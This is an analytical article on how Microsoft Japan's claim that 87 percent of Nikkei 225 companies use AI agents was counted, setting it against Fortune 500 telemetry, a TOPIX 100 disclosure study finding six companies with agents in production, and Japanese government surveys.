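# Microsoft Japan's finding that 87% of Nikkei 225 companies use AI agents

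## What Microsoft Japan reported in July 2026

On 27 July 2026, Microsoft Japan published a blog post titled 「日経225企業の87％がAIエージェントを活用」 ("87 percent of Nikkei 225 companies use AI agents"). The Nikkei 225 is an index of 225 large companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, with tools or company data. The trade publication Cloud Watch covered the post the next morning in *日経225企業の87％がAIエージェント活用、カギは「組織の再設計」* (2026), which adds that the key is "redesign of the organization". The headline puts that phrase in quotation marks and ends with Microsoft Japan's name, which is how Japanese news sites usually mark a statement as the company's own.

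The 87% figure is a count that anyone with the list of companies and a definition of "use" could in principle check. The recommendation amounts to a causal claim that companies get more out of agents when they change their processes, roles and approvals to suit them. Even an accurate count of users cannot support that claim. Supporting it would require comparing results at companies that reorganized with results at similar companies that kept their old structure.

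The headline also leaves out what redesign is the key to, but the most likely answer is business results. In a 28 July review of its financial year, Microsoft (2026) wrote that customers had moved from experimenting with AI to using it for "real-world business outcomes", and it praised companies that put AI at the core of how they operate.

According to Cloud Watch, the Japanese post covers the state of AI agent use among companies, examples from customers, and Microsoft Japan's own use. It also explains two products, Copilot Cowork and Microsoft Scout. Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) describes Cowork as taking on a task of several steps and returning a finished result, and Scout as staying active in the background with its own identity and permissions. Cowork became generally available only in June 2026, so most of the companies in the 87 percent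 had probably started with older and simpler agents.

Microsoft Japan seems to have written the Nikkei 225 post mainly for readers in Japan. Microsoft's English-language news page for Asia carried items about Australia and Singapore in late July, but no version of the post (Microsoft, 2026).

### The companies in the index

The newspaper publisher Nikkei picks the 225 companies from the Prime Market, the top tier of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and reviews the list twice a year. It selects heavily traded shares and balances the list across industries, so the index includes carmakers, banks, railways, drug makers and power companies as well as technology groups. Toyota, Sony and Fast Retailing, which owns the clothing chain Uniqlo, are members. Companies with higher share prices carry more weight in the index, but a percentage of companies normally counts each one equally. If Microsoft Japan's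 figure does too, 87 percent is 195 or 196 of the 225 companies.

Nearly all Japanese companies are outside the index. It excludes more than a thousand companies on the Prime Market, the smaller companies on the exchange's Standard and Growth markets, and all unlisted companies, including large ones such as the drinks group Suntory Holdings. Small and medium-sized businesses make up more than 99 percent of Japan's companies and employ roughly 70 percent of company employees, but we can learn almost nothing about them from the index.

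The more departments a company has, the more likely it is that at least one uses an AI agent, even if the company is no more enthusiastic about AI than a smaller one. If a company has 100 departments, each with an independent 2 percent chance of using an agent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. With five such departments, it is about 10 percent. These numbers are invented, and real departments copy one another, so their chances aren't independent. Microsoft Japan may also have required more than use by a single department. Still, the example shows that a very high share of large companies could use agents even if each used them very little.

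### Microsoft Japan and what it sells

Microsoft Japan is Microsoft's oldest subsidiary outside the United States, its president, Miki Tsusaka, noted in a New Year message (Microsoft Japan, 2026). It sells the Windows operating system, office programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook, security software, and Azure, a cloud platform where companies rent computing power. Most of its AI products are branded Copilot.

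*Microsoftの最新動向* ("The latest from Microsoft"; Yamamoto, 2025), a set of slides from the company's public-sector division, lays out Microsoft's AI products from the most general to the most specialised. Copilot Chat, the most general, answers questions with information from the internet. Microsoft 365 Copilot also uses the customer's own mail, meetings and files. Next come simple agents that staff can put together quickly, and then agents for a particular job, which a customer makes in Copilot Studio with little programming. The most specialised products are fully custom agents for a whole industry, built on Azure. A company that bought almost any of these products beyond plain chat could reasonably describe itself as a user of AI agents.

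Microsoft sells the products whose use it reports, so it has a stake in the percentage. It also has a stake in the recommendation, because in July 2026 it set up Frontier Company, a business for customers who want help changing how they work. Customers who accept that agents need a redesigned organization are natural clients for it. The techpartner.news article *Microsoft invests US$2.5b into new Frontier Company operating business* put the investment at 2.5 billion US dollars. According to the Swiss trade magazine IT Reseller (2026), Frontier Company is meant for firms that want to move from testing AI to using it every day, and its stated aims include more efficient processes and better proof that spending on AI pays off.

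The 87% figure may still be accurate, since Microsoft is probably better placed than anyone else to see which large companies use its agents. But Microsoft chose what to call an agent and how much use a company needed to be counted, and it had no commercial reason to set strict criteria.

### Chat assistants and agents

A chat assistant answers one request at a time, whereas an agent goes on to the next step without waiting for the user.

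Suppose a sales clerk has to bill a customer for work on terms agreed by email. With a chat assistant, the clerk finds the email, pastes it into the chat window and asks for a list of the items to bill. The clerk then copies the items from the assistant's reply into the company's invoice form, perhaps asks the assistant for help with the tax, checks the total and saves the file. The assistant has done some of the reading and writing, but the clerk has managed the job from start to finish.

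With an agent, the clerk asks for an invoice based on the customer's email. The software finds the email, picks out the items and prices, and fills in the form. A more capable agent then compares the total with the email and corrects any field that does not match. The clerk gets a completed draft to approve. Yamamoto presented one such function, Agent Mode in Word, which fills in an invoice form from an email. It can also write meeting minutes in the company's format or turn an employee's report into an appraisal. It works inside an existing Word file, so nobody has to copy text from a chat window.

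The agent saves more labour, but it also changes where in the process people notice mistakes. If a customer has negotiated a discount in a later email, a clerk who copies the items by hand has a fair chance of noticing both prices, while a clerk who receives a finished invoice sees only one and has to go back to the correspondence to check it. Checking becomes a larger part of the job, and someone has to decide who does it and how thoroughly. This is one practical reason why discussions of agents lead so quickly to discussions of reorganization.

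Microsoft's own descriptions vary on how much software must do alone to count as an agent. In a post about its Japanese customers, it defined agents as autonomous systems that can "reason, respond, and act with minimal human input". Scout fits that definition well because it keeps working in the background. The invoice function in Word fits it loosely, because a person starts it and a person approves the result. Three days after the blog post, a Microsoft Japan technologist described the shift more broadly in a talk at Japan's Justice Ministry, *生成AIの技術的な到達点と、公共での安全な活用に向けて* (公森, 2026), saying that AI was moving from "thinking" to "creating" to "acting by itself". The invoice function sits somewhere between creating and acting.

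The vagueness limits what the 87 percent figure can show. When Microsoft announced a 10-billion-dollar investment in Japan, it said that 94 percent of Nikkei 225 companies use Microsoft 365 Copilot. If both figures cover all 225 companies, only about 16 more companies use the assistant, which answers questions, than use agents, which carry out work. Such a small gap would be surprising if "use" meant that agents ran a large part of a company's operations, but it is easy to understand if "use" includes a few employees trying a function that came with software their company already had.

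Microsoft's Cyber Pulse report found that more than 80 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, also use AI agents. It found that employees without technical training had made many of those agents with tools that need little or no programming, so a company can acquire agents without any decision by its management.

### The briefing of 3 August 2026

A week after the blog post, Tsusaka presented Microsoft Japan's strategy for the 2027 financial year, which began on 1 July. She has been president since February 2023 and, according to her official Microsoft profile, *Miki Tsusaka*, is responsible for all the company's products, services and support in Japan. She previously spent more than 30 years at Boston Consulting Group.

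As the title of Cloud Watch's *日本マイクロソフトが描く業務プロセス変革と最新セキュリティ戦略* (2026) indicates, the briefing was about business process changes and security, a theme close to that of the post. Tsusaka recalled that the generative AI boom began around the time she took over. She said that Copilot was only three years old and that she had not expected the industry to change so much. She added that the spread of AI in Japan was accelerating even by world standards.

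Her remark was about speed, and a country can speed up from a low starting point. Fortune noted in its 2025 profile *Miki Tsusaka* that Japanese companies might lag behind other regions in adopting AI. Microsoft has since reported that nearly one in five working-age people in Japan uses generative AI, slightly above the world average of roughly one in six, but that figure covers individuals rather than companies. The reported share of Nikkei 225 companies using Copilot has also risen. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put it at 85 percent at an earlier event in Tokyo, according to Counterpoint Research's *Microsoft’s New AI Strategy Unveiled in Tokyo*. The rise to 94 percent is real if Microsoft counted the same way both times, but a share that high has little room left to show acceleration. Any further growth would have to show up in how many people at each company use the software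 and what work they give it.

Tsusaka had argued for reorganization well before the 87 percent figure appeared. In her New Year message for Microsoft Japan, she predicted that AI would grow from an assistant into something that manages and carries out whole business processes alongside people. She expected many "frontier organizations" to emerge in Japan, by which she meant organizations that grow very fast through mixed teams of people and AI. She wrote that to become one, companies needed company-wide AI rules and a structure that lets departments work together, and should put more resources into "people and processes" than into the technology.

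So the July post added a new figure to advice that Microsoft Japan was already giving, and the advice was not specific to Japan. In June, Microsoft (2026) presented survey results from Malaysia and warned of a growing gap between the adoption of AI and the way companies design work. Employees there were moving faster than their organizations, and only about one in three AI users thought their leaders were clearly and consistently aligned on AI.

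On 4 September 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that Tsusaka and Yang Hou would lead its business across Asia.

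## How a figure like 87 percent is counted

Whoever calculates a figure like 87 percent has to decide which companies to include, what counts as an agent, how much use is enough, what period to cover and which data to use. Cloud Watch's headline and summary of Microsoft Japan's post identify the companies as the Nikkei 225, but they don't define an agent or state the minimum level of use, the period or the data source. Changing any one of these choices could move the percentage by tens of points, even if no company changed what it does.

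### The companies in the denominator

Read plainly, the headline means that 195 or 196 of the 225 companies in the index use AI agents. But Microsoft Japan could also have got 87 percent by dividing by a smaller number of companies. If it had surveyed the whole index and 150 companies had replied, 130 users would make 87 percent of respondents but only 58 percent of the index. If it had counted only companies that use Microsoft 365 Copilot, the total would be 211 or 212, based on Microsoft's own figure of 94 percent, and 87 percent of that is about 184 companies.

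The count also depends on what is treated as part of each company. A large Japanese group has a listed parent and often dozens or hundreds of subsidiaries, while a software maker records use by customer account, which Microsoft calls a tenant. One enterprise can have several tenants, and in November 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced a tool for managing agents across all of them. Whoever counts users in a stock index has to match tenants to listed companies. The share is higher if a parent counts as a user when one small subsidiary has a single agent.

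### How much use is enough

The earlier example of a company with 100 departments has a general form. Let a company have n departments, and let each have an agent with probability p, independently of the others. A given department has no agent with probability 1 − p, so all n have none with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one department has an agent, and the company counts as a user. The probability of that is

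1 − (1 − p)^n.

With n = 100 and p = 2 percent, it gives the 87 percent of the earlier example.

The formula also gives the share of departments that must have an agent for the company figure to reach 87 percent. That share is about 18 percent if each company has 10 departments, 2 percent if it has 100, and 0.2 percent if it has 1,000.

The percentage falls quickly if the rule requires more than one department to use agents. The table shows the same imaginary companies, with 100 departments each and a 2 percent chance per department, under different counting rules.

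| Departments that must have an agent | Share of companies that count | Companies out of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 87% | 195 |
| At least 2 | 60% | 134 |
| At least 3 | 32% | 73 |
| At least 5 | 5% | 11 |

In every row, the average company has agents in two out of a hundred departments, yet a press office could truthfully announce an adoption rate of either 87 percent or 5 percent.

These figures are not estimates for the Nikkei 225. They assume that departments adopt agents independently, which is a poor assumption when departments share managers, budgets and an IT policy. Suppose instead that half the companies forbid agents, and each department in the other half has a 4 percent chance of having one. The average chance across all departments is still 2 percent, but the share of companies with at least one agent drops from 87 to 49 percent, and the share with agents in five or more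 departments rises from 5 to 19 percent. If all the departments in a company always acted together, only 2 percent of companies would have any agents, and those companies would have them in every department.

If departments in the same company tend to adopt agents together, it takes more use inside companies to reach 87 percent than the simple example suggests, which makes the real figure somewhat more impressive. The simple example, which treats departments as independent, is near the lowest level of use that an 87 percent share allows.

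The length of the period has a similar effect. Suppose that in any given week, there is a one-in-five chance that somebody at a company uses an agent. About 20 percent of such companies will be counted over one week, 59 percent over four weeks, and more than 94 percent over a quarter. A count of companies that have ever used an agent can only go up, because it still includes companies that tried one and gave up.

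### Microsoft's definition for the Fortune 500

Microsoft has published more of its method for the American claim that over 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies use agents. Its post *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI agents* (2026), from 10 February, includes a chart of industries. According to the source note, the chart uses Microsoft's telemetry, the usage data it records from its own products. The chart covers agents that customers built with Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, a simpler tool, and that were in use during the last 28 days of November 2025.

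The 28 days are exactly four weeks, so each weekday is counted equally often. The rule is stricter than counting every agent that exists, because an agent nobody used in that period isn't counted. But the note sets no minimum number of users or tasks, so as worded, one employee running one agent once could be enough for a company to qualify.

The note applies to the industry chart, not to the 80 percent. Microsoft also published a methodology paragraph for the whole report, Cyber Pulse, with its Baltic announcement. That paragraph describes telemetry from the same two tools but gives no dates. The 80 percent very probably comes from the same data, and perhaps from the same four weeks.

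The definition is narrow in one way because it covers only some tools. In Cyber Pulse, Microsoft wrote that customers also build agents on Foundry, its platform for developers, and on Fabric, its platform for company data. A count limited to Copilot Studio and Agent Builder would leave out agents built on Foundry, as well as any from competitors.

The February post defines agents broadly enough to include those that work in "assistive modes, responding to user prompts", as well as those that carry out tasks with little human input. A small agent that answers employees' questions about the holiday policy is hard to tell apart from a chat assistant with a document attached, but it can count as much as an agent that handles insurance claims overnight.

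Even with a published source note, readers can easily mistake what a percentage is a share of. The February post describes software and technology (16 percent), manufacturing (13), financial institutions (11) and retail (9) as leading industries in the use of agents. These figures are probably each industry's share of all the active agents Microsoft recorded. If only 16 percent of software companies had agents, that would be very hard to reconcile with more than 80 percent of the Fortune 500 using them.

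Regional shares also seem to have been misreported as growth rates. Chambers, in *Majority of Fortune 500 firms now using AI agents*, wrote that adoption had risen by 42 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 29 percent in the United States and 19 percent in Asia. These figures add up to 90, which would be a coincidence for growth rates but makes sense for shares of a worldwide total, with the remaining 10 percent in the rest of the world. The article appeared in Technology Record, a magazine published with Microsoft's support, and leaves out the 28-day window given in the company's post. Since even a friendly trade magazine omitted the definition, it is not very surprising that a Japanese news summary did too.

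Microsoft has since given other figures for the Fortune 500, which depend heavily on what counts as an agent. In its report on Microsoft's results for the quarter to March 2026, the investment research firm Zacks said that nearly 90 percent of these companies run agents made with Copilot Studio. On an earnings call on 29 July, Microsoft (2026) said that nearly 90 percent connect their agents to company data using Foundry, Fabric or a related product called Work IQ. A day later, Microsoft said that half use Copilot Cowork.

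Cowork, a single product, had gone from first idea to use at half the Fortune 500 in six months. Counting only software like Cowork as "agents" would give about 250 of the 500 companies, while including simpler agents would give nearly 450, and both figures come from the same company in the same week.

Cloud Watch's summary does not link the Japanese 87 percent to any of these definitions. The figure looks fairly ordinary next to the American ones, since large US companies with Microsoft contracts also reach 80 to 90 percent on a loose definition.

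### Telemetry and survey answers

Telemetry has advantages over surveys. The software maker has records for all its customers, so it needs no sample, and nobody can exaggerate their use. A chief executive may not know that an accounting team in Osaka made an agent last month, but the team's use of it will be in the log.

A maker's telemetry covers only its own products, so a company that runs all its agents on software from Google or Salesforce would count as a non-user in Microsoft's data. If the 87 percent comes from telemetry, the share of Nikkei 225 companies using agents from any maker must be at least as high, and is probably higher. Microsoft's telemetry may also miss many of the agents that staff use without their employer's approval. In the figures Microsoft published with Cyber Pulse, 29 percent of employees admitted to using such agents.

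A survey can cover every maker's software, but respondents interpret the questions for themselves. Microsoft's *APAC emerges as global AI frontrunner* (2025) reported that 53 percent of business leaders in Asia and the Pacific were already using agents to fully automate business processes. As worded, that is a much higher standard than using an agent once in four weeks. But this was April 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now, and some of those leaders were probably thinking of processes in which people still did much of the work.

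The 53 percent is also a share of leaders. Two managers from the same company can both answer, and can give different answers, but a share of companies includes each company only once. One kind of figure can't be converted into the other without knowing which company each leader works for.

Surveys can also ask about plans, and readers of a press release can easily mistake the percentage expecting to use AI for the percentage already using it. When Microsoft announced its investment in Japan, it cited the same 2025 survey's finding that roughly 80 percent of Japanese executives anticipate moving toward collaboration between people and AI. That figure is close to 87 percent, but an executive can anticipate this change even if the company uses no agents.

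Some publications mix the two kinds of data. Cyber Pulse combines the telemetry with a 2025 survey of 1,725 data security leaders in several countries, so a reader has to check which source each percentage comes from. Microsoft Japan could have used either or both.

### Why 85 and 87 percent do not form a trend

Nadella's figure of 85 percent for Copilot dates from 27 March 2025, sixteen months before the blog post. Counterpoint Research reported it without saying how much a company had to use Copilot to be counted, and added that many of the companies had set up specialised teams for the technology.

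Nadella's 85 percent was the share of companies that used Copilot, while the 87 percent in the July post is the share that use agents. The later figure to compare with the 85 percent is therefore the 94 percent for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Comparing the 85 percent with the 87 percent would make the market seem to have nearly stopped growing, with a rise of about four companies in sixteen months, from 191 or 192 to 195 or 196.

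Measuring growth in agent use would require an earlier count of agent users in the same index, made by the same rule. That count could have been far below 85 percent. At the March 2025 event, Microsoft was still demonstrating Researcher and Analyst, two agents it had only recently announced. Agent use at these companies may have grown enormously since then, but comparing 85 percent with 87 percent would not show it.

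The rise from 85 to 94 percent is a better but imperfect comparison. Counterpoint Research referred to "Microsoft Copilot", a brand that covers several products, while the later announcement named Microsoft 365 Copilot. Nikkei also changes some of the companies in the index at its regular reviews, so the share can move a little when a company that uses Copilot replaces one that doesn't.

If the 94 percent figure for Microsoft 365 Copilot and the 87 percent figure for agents both cover the full index at about the same time, at most 14 companies don't use Copilot. At least 181 of the roughly 195 agent users, or more than nine in ten, must then also use Copilot. Nearly all of them added Microsoft's agents to software they already had.

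### Counting agents instead of companies

Unlike a share of companies, the number of agents has no upper limit. Microsoft publishes a count from Agent 365, its product for tracking and controlling agents, which it launched in May 2026. On the July earnings call, it reported nearly 40 million registered agents at tens of thousands of companies. By 28 October there were over 50 million, up more than 30 percent in a quarter (Duprey, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents*). Microsoft also wrote in a 17 November post that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents since the launch.

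The July figure works out at somewhere between 400 and 2,000 agents per company, because "tens of thousands" could mean 20,000 or 90,000. That range is believable for a large business, since the clothing company Levi Strauss, which Nadella mentioned on the same call, is bringing more than 1,000 agents onto one platform. However, it is an average, and a few giant customers may account for much of the total.

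The count is looser than the Fortune 500 figure because it includes agents from other makers. Once a customer connects a platform such as Salesforce's or Amazon's, Agent 365 copies that platform's agents into its register. The total can therefore rise by thousands in an afternoon without anyone making a new agent. Some of the 30 percent growth probably comes from these imports, but the published figures don't show how much.

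A registered agent may also be idle. The Fortune 500 data left out agents that nobody used for four weeks, but an agent made for one meeting in June may well still be in the register in November. The number of actions that agents take is a better sign of use. Duprey quotes Nadella as saying that customers had used Purview, Microsoft's data protection and auditing software, to audit over 7.6 billion agent activities to date, five times the total a quarter earlier. If so, about four-fifths of that total was added in the latest quarter. This scale suggests that many agents are active, although part of the increase may come from customers who had only just started auditing.

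All of these totals are worldwide, so they add nothing about the Nikkei 225 companies. A more useful figure for Japan would apply a strict standard to each company in the index. Microsoft already has one for Copilot. It describes a customer as having "high usage" when more than 80 percent of the customer's users are active in a month. On the July call it said that the time customers take to reach that level had fallen from months to days, but it didn't say how many had reached it. The share of Nikkei 225 companies that met the same standard for agents would very likely be well below 87 percent, and it would show how far agents had spread among their staff.

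## Other counts of AI use in Japanese companies

In November 2026, the Japanese company Marketing Planner found AI agents in regular use at only six of the companies in the TOPIX 100, an index of 100 of the largest and most heavily traded companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Many TOPIX 100 companies are also in the Nikkei 225. Less than four months earlier, Microsoft Japan had counted 87 percent of Nikkei 225 companies as users of agents.

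### The TOPIX 100 study

Marketing Planner called its study 「上場企業100社のAI活用実態調査 2026」 ("Survey of how 100 listed companies actually use AI, 2026"). 久遠 (2026) describes the method and main results in *TOPIX100企業の生成AI本番運用66社、AIエージェントは6社にとどまる マーケティングプランナー調査*, an article on the news site Media Innovation. From 5 to 7 November, Marketing Planner reviewed 620 public documents, including annual securities reports, integrated reports and press releases. It extracted 577 AI projects, each with a quotation from the original text and a link to the source.

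Staff at 66 of the 100 companies used generative AI, which produces text or other content on request, in their daily work rather than just in a trial. Only six companies used agents this way. Another 20 were testing or planning agents, so 26 in total were using, testing or planning them.

Companies most often used AI, or planned to use it, to find and research information (38 companies), followed by drafting documents (30) and analyzing data and forecasting (25). A chat assistant can do much of this work, which helps explain why 66 companies used generative AI daily while so few used agents.

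Marketing Planner had noticed that companies often called software an "AI agent" when it did not behave like one, so it judged software by its function. To count as an agent, the AI had to check something, decide what to do about it and carry out the decision, in an unbroken sequence. Software that tells an employee how much the company pays for a hotel would not qualify, but software that reads an expense claim and then approves it or sends it back would. The AI at Ajinomoto's accounting company does roughly that. The invoice function in Word would probably not qualify, because a person approves the draft.

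Some cases are still debatable. Panasonic Holdings, another of the six, uses AI to check items in technical drawings against specifications, but it is not obvious how much the AI decides or does once it finds a mismatch.

Two AI systems applied the test independently. Their results differed in 26 cases, or about 4.5 percent if both systems tested all 577 projects. The editors settled those cases by reading the original text.

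Such a low rate of disagreement is reassuring only if the two systems make unrelated mistakes. If each system misjudges a project with probability e, independently of the other, they disagree when exactly one is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this equal to 4.5 percent gives e as about 2.3 percent. The systems would then both be wrong with probability e², or about 0.05 percent, less than one project in 577.

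But AI systems learn from much the same text, so a vague sentence in an annual report could easily mislead both in the same way. The editors stepped in only when the systems disagreed and would have missed a shared mistake. The total was only six companies, so two or three such mistakes would change it considerably.

### What companies disclose

Marketing Planner could count only what companies had made public, so its results can't distinguish a company that has no agents from one that uses them but has never written about them. Companies have no general duty to list their agents, and few would tell investors about one that sorts a single department's email. The study also used only about six documents per company on average, which is few for groups this large.

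Annual documents also go out of date. Most large Japanese companies end their financial year in March and file their securities reports around June. If a company started using an agent in August and issued no press release, Marketing Planner could easily have missed it in November.

On the other hand, companies like to publicise agents when they have something to announce. "AI agent" was the fastest-rising keyword in 425,252 press releases that companies issued through PR TIMES from January to October 2026, according to AdverTimes' *プレスリリース42.5万件を分析 キーワード急上昇1位は「AIエージェント」* (2026). Many of those releases probably came from companies with agents to sell, so the trend is better evidence of the term's popularity than of how many companies use the software.

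A count based on the name could therefore have come out much higher. Staff at the drug maker Santen have built more than 4,000 agents, according to IT Leaders' *“アンバサダー”が現場のAI活用を牽引、約4000のエージェントを構築* (2026). The one Santen showed the press helps sales representatives practise conversations through role-play. It may be very useful, but it probably would not pass a test that requires the AI to make a decision and carry it out.

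Selective disclosure also distorts the savings figures, but in the opposite direction. Companies had published how much work AI saved them in 21 cases. The median reduction was 70 percent, and the reduction was at least half in 17 cases. Companies have much less reason to publish disappointing results, so the median probably reflects their better projects.

Marketing Planner also has a commercial interest. It runs AIエージェントナビ ("AI Agent Navi"), a website about AI agents, where it offers the study free as a short version, a detailed version and a spreadsheet. A free study that journalists quote is good publicity for the site. A surprisingly low count gives readers reason to think that most companies still need advice, but a high count would also have made a good headline, so the interest does not clearly favour a low one. The spreadsheet lists all 577 projects with company names, so readers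 can check the classifications.

### The Finance Ministry's survey

Japan's Finance Ministry (2026), in *地域におけるＡＩ活用を巡る現状* ("The current state of AI use in the regions"), found that 75 percent of companies used AI. Its regional offices interviewed 1,103 companies between early December 2025 and early January 2026, and the ministry published the results on 29 January. The share was 89 percent among large companies, 66 percent among medium-sized companies and 65 percent among small ones.

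The interviewers also asked about AI use roughly five years earlier, when 11 percent of the companies used it. Among large companies, use rose from 19 to 89 percent. The earlier figures depend on what people remembered in 2025, but misremembering is unlikely to explain more than a small part of such a large change.

The ministry's figures cover all kinds of AI, including image recognition that factories use to inspect products and software that places orders for shops. The ministry did not ask about agents separately, but one of its examples resembles an agent. A property company had linked several AI tools to automatically handle tasks such as summarising email, searching for information and answering customers, and it expected to save about 60,000 working hours a year.

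HCAMag's *AI use at Japanese companies surges* presented the result as three in four businesses in Japan, but the sample does not support this. The regional offices interviewed companies they talk to regularly for their economic reports. Of the 1,103 companies, 463 (42 percent) were large, although large companies make up less than 1 percent of all companies in Japan. Weighting each size group by its share of all companies would bring the result close to the 65 percent found for small companies. Even that could be too high if companies in regular contact with a ministry are better organised than most.

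In the same survey, the ministry sorted uses of AI into 12 categories, such as writing text, analysing customers and managing stock. Of the 831 companies that used AI, 393 (47 percent) used it for only one or two of these, and 166 (20 percent) for five or more. Use by individuals was much lower. In a separate survey by Indeed Hiring Lab, cited by HCAMag, 18 percent of employees in Japan used AI at work at least once a month.

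The ministry's 89 percent for large companies using any AI in January and Microsoft Japan's 87 percent for Nikkei 225 companies using agents by July cover different groups. Many of the ministry's large companies are probably much smaller than those in the index, where the share using some kind of AI must be close to 100 percent. The similar figures therefore don't mean that nearly every large company using AI in January was using agents by July.

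### Surveys that ask about agents

Two other surveys published in 2026 deal with agents more directly. IPA, a government-affiliated agency for information technology, published *DX 動向 2026* (2026) on 30 July, three days after Microsoft Japan's post. IPA received valid answers from 1,799 companies between mid-April and mid-June, with executives or technology departments answering for each company. In the survey, 42.3 percent of companies were using AI and another 15.7 percent were trialling it.

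IPA asked companies that were using, testing or considering generative AI which departments used it and, separately, which used agents. Of these companies, 71.9 percent used generative AI in the IT department and 69.0 percent in corporate planning. Use was lower in departments closer to physical work, such as manufacturing (35.7 percent) and distribution (23.9 percent). Agent use was low in every department.

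The same companies also described how they used generative AI, and could give more than one answer. Individual employees used it for their work at 63.3 percent of the companies, but only 11.9 percent had built it into a department's processes. An agent that checks, decides and acts usually has to be part of a process, because it must receive work and pass on the result. Probably only a small minority of the companies could therefore run such agents in daily work.

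In IPA's survey, 44.0 percent of companies said they had introduced generative AI, but only 42.3 percent said they had introduced AI, which IPA defines as including generative AI. The second figure should be at least as high as the first if the same companies answered both questions. Some respondents probably understood "AI" more narrowly than IPA did, or skipped one of the questions. Differences in how respondents understand "agent", a less common word, could presumably affect results much more.

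The companies in JUAS's *企業IT動向調査2026* (2026) are more like those in the Nikkei 225. JUAS, an association of companies that use information systems, invited 4,500 listed and comparable companies to take part in September and October 2025, and 957 replied. It asked what their IT departments were doing about an in-house platform for generative AI, "including AI agents". IT departments at 9.6 percent of the companies were working on such a platform and had achieved results. Those at another 25.3 percent were working on one but had yet to confirm any results, and those at 25.2 percent were considering one.

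A platform with no agents could also count here, so the 9.6 percent is not the share of companies using agents. The question also leaves out agents that came with purchased software, which may well be the most common kind among Microsoft's customers. Only about one in five invited companies replied, and those with something to report may have been more willing to reply.

Several other surveys give figures that readers could confuse with Microsoft Japan's 87 percent. In spring 2026, PwC (2026) surveyed 932 managers in Japan at organizations with sales of at least 50 billion yen, and 87 percent said their company was using generative AI or had specific projects under way. This is a share of managers rather than companies, and it covers all generative AI, not just agents. Japan's communications ministry (2026) reported that 68.9 percent of respondents worked for companies with a policy of using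 generative AI, either actively or in limited areas, up from 49.7 percent a year earlier. A company can have such a policy before anyone there has used the software.

*「企業IT利活用動向調査2026」から見る日本企業のDX、AI活用、ランサムウェア被害の実態* (入谷, 2026) analyses a January 2026 survey by the foundation JIPDEC of more than 1,100 companies. Only 36 percent of them could use AI at the "business level", a stricter standard than having some employees draft emails with it.

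| Source | Date of data | Who was counted | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Japan, in Cloud Watch | Published July 2026 | Nikkei 225 companies | Use of AI agents | 87% |
| Marketing Planner, in 久遠 | November 2026 | TOPIX 100 companies | Agents in production | 6% |
| Marketing Planner, in 久遠 | November 2026 | TOPIX 100 companies | Agents in production, on trial or planned | 26% |
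| Marketing Planner, in 久遠 | November 2026 | TOPIX 100 companies | Internal generative AI in production | 66% |
| Finance Ministry | December 2025 to January 2026 | 1,103 companies | Any AI | 75% (large companies: 89%) |
| IPA | April to June 2026 | 1,799 companies | Any AI, including trials | 58% |
| JUAS | September to October 2025 | 957 listed and comparable companies | IT department working on an AI platform, with or without results so far | 35% |
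| JIPDEC, in 入谷 | January 2026 | More than 1,100 companies | AI at the "business level" | 36% |
| PwC | Spring 2026 | 932 managers | Generative AI in use or under way | 87% |
| Communications ministry | Financial year 2025 | Respondents at companies | Policy of using generative AI | 69% |

### From 87 to 6

Microsoft Japan and Marketing Planner could both be right, because they counted different companies at different times, using different evidence and probably different counting rules.

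The choice of companies explains very little of the difference between the counts. If 87 percent of the Nikkei 225 use agents, only 29 or 30 companies in the index do not. If 90 of the TOPIX 100 companies were also in the Nikkei 225, at least 60 of them would be users, even if all 30 non-users were among the 90. The number of users could fall to six only if the two indexes had no more than 36 companies in common, which is very unlikely because both consist of heavily traded shares and include most of Japan's best-known large companies. The TOPIX 100 companies are also larger on average, which should make them more likely to have an agent somewhere.

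The difference in month doesn't explain the gap either. Agent use was growing, so the November count should have been higher than the July one, but it was lower. Some of the documents Marketing Planner read were probably months old, but a July study would have had the same weakness in its evidence.

The published figures give a rough measure of the effect of requiring production use, but they don't measure the other effects. With the same definition and evidence, including trials and plans raises the count from 6 to 26. A loose rule could reasonably count trials as use, but not plans, so the number of companies using agents in any way is somewhere between 6 and 26.

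To get from 26 to 87, we have to consider the definition and the evidence together. Imagine 100 large companies, 87 of which use something that Microsoft would call an agent. Let f be the share of those 87 whose agents can check, decide and act. Let p be the share of the remaining companies that have such an agent in production, and let d be the share of those that have disclosed it. Marketing Planner's result then means that

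87 × f × p × d = 6,

so f × p × d is about 0.07.

The study gives a rough value for p of 0.23 (6 out of 26), although p must be higher if some of the other 20 companies had only plans. With p at 0.23, f × d is about 0.30.

Generative AI figures give a rough guide to d. Marketing Planner found public evidence that 66 percent of the TOPIX 100 had generative AI in production, while Microsoft says that 94 percent of the Nikkei 225 use Microsoft 365 Copilot. Dividing 66 by 94 gives 0.7, a crude estimate because the two figures cover different companies and not every company that uses Copilot has generative AI in production. If companies disclosed agents at the same rate, f would be about 0.43, so fewer than half of the companies that Microsoft counts would have an agent that passes the stricter test.

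Companies probably disclose agents less often than that, since a chat assistant for the whole staff is more newsworthy than an agent in one accounting team. If d were 0.3, f would have to be 1, meaning that every company in Microsoft's count has an agent that passes the test. The definition would then explain none of the gap.

That seems unlikely. If Microsoft Japan defined agents as loosely as Microsoft did for the Fortune 500, many of the companies in its 87 percent would fail a test that requires decisions and actions. IPA's survey is further evidence against it. Respondents reported little use of agents in a questionnaire, which didn't depend on what their companies had published. This is fairly weak evidence about the Nikkei 225, because IPA's sample included many smaller companies.

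Together, the definition and the requirement that agents be in production use could therefore account for most of the gap. The effect of incomplete disclosure cannot be measured without asking the companies, and it overlaps with the effect of the definition. For example, a small agent that answers questions about holidays does not meet Marketing Planner's definition, but a company that uses one would also be unlikely to mention it in its annual report. Either difference could explain why the company is missing from the count.

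Marketing Planner found six TOPIX 100 companies with agents that meet the stricter test and are in production. If companies disclosed between 30 and 70 percent of such agents, the actual number of companies would be about 9 to 20. That range is a rough guess.

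## How the agents work and how companies control them

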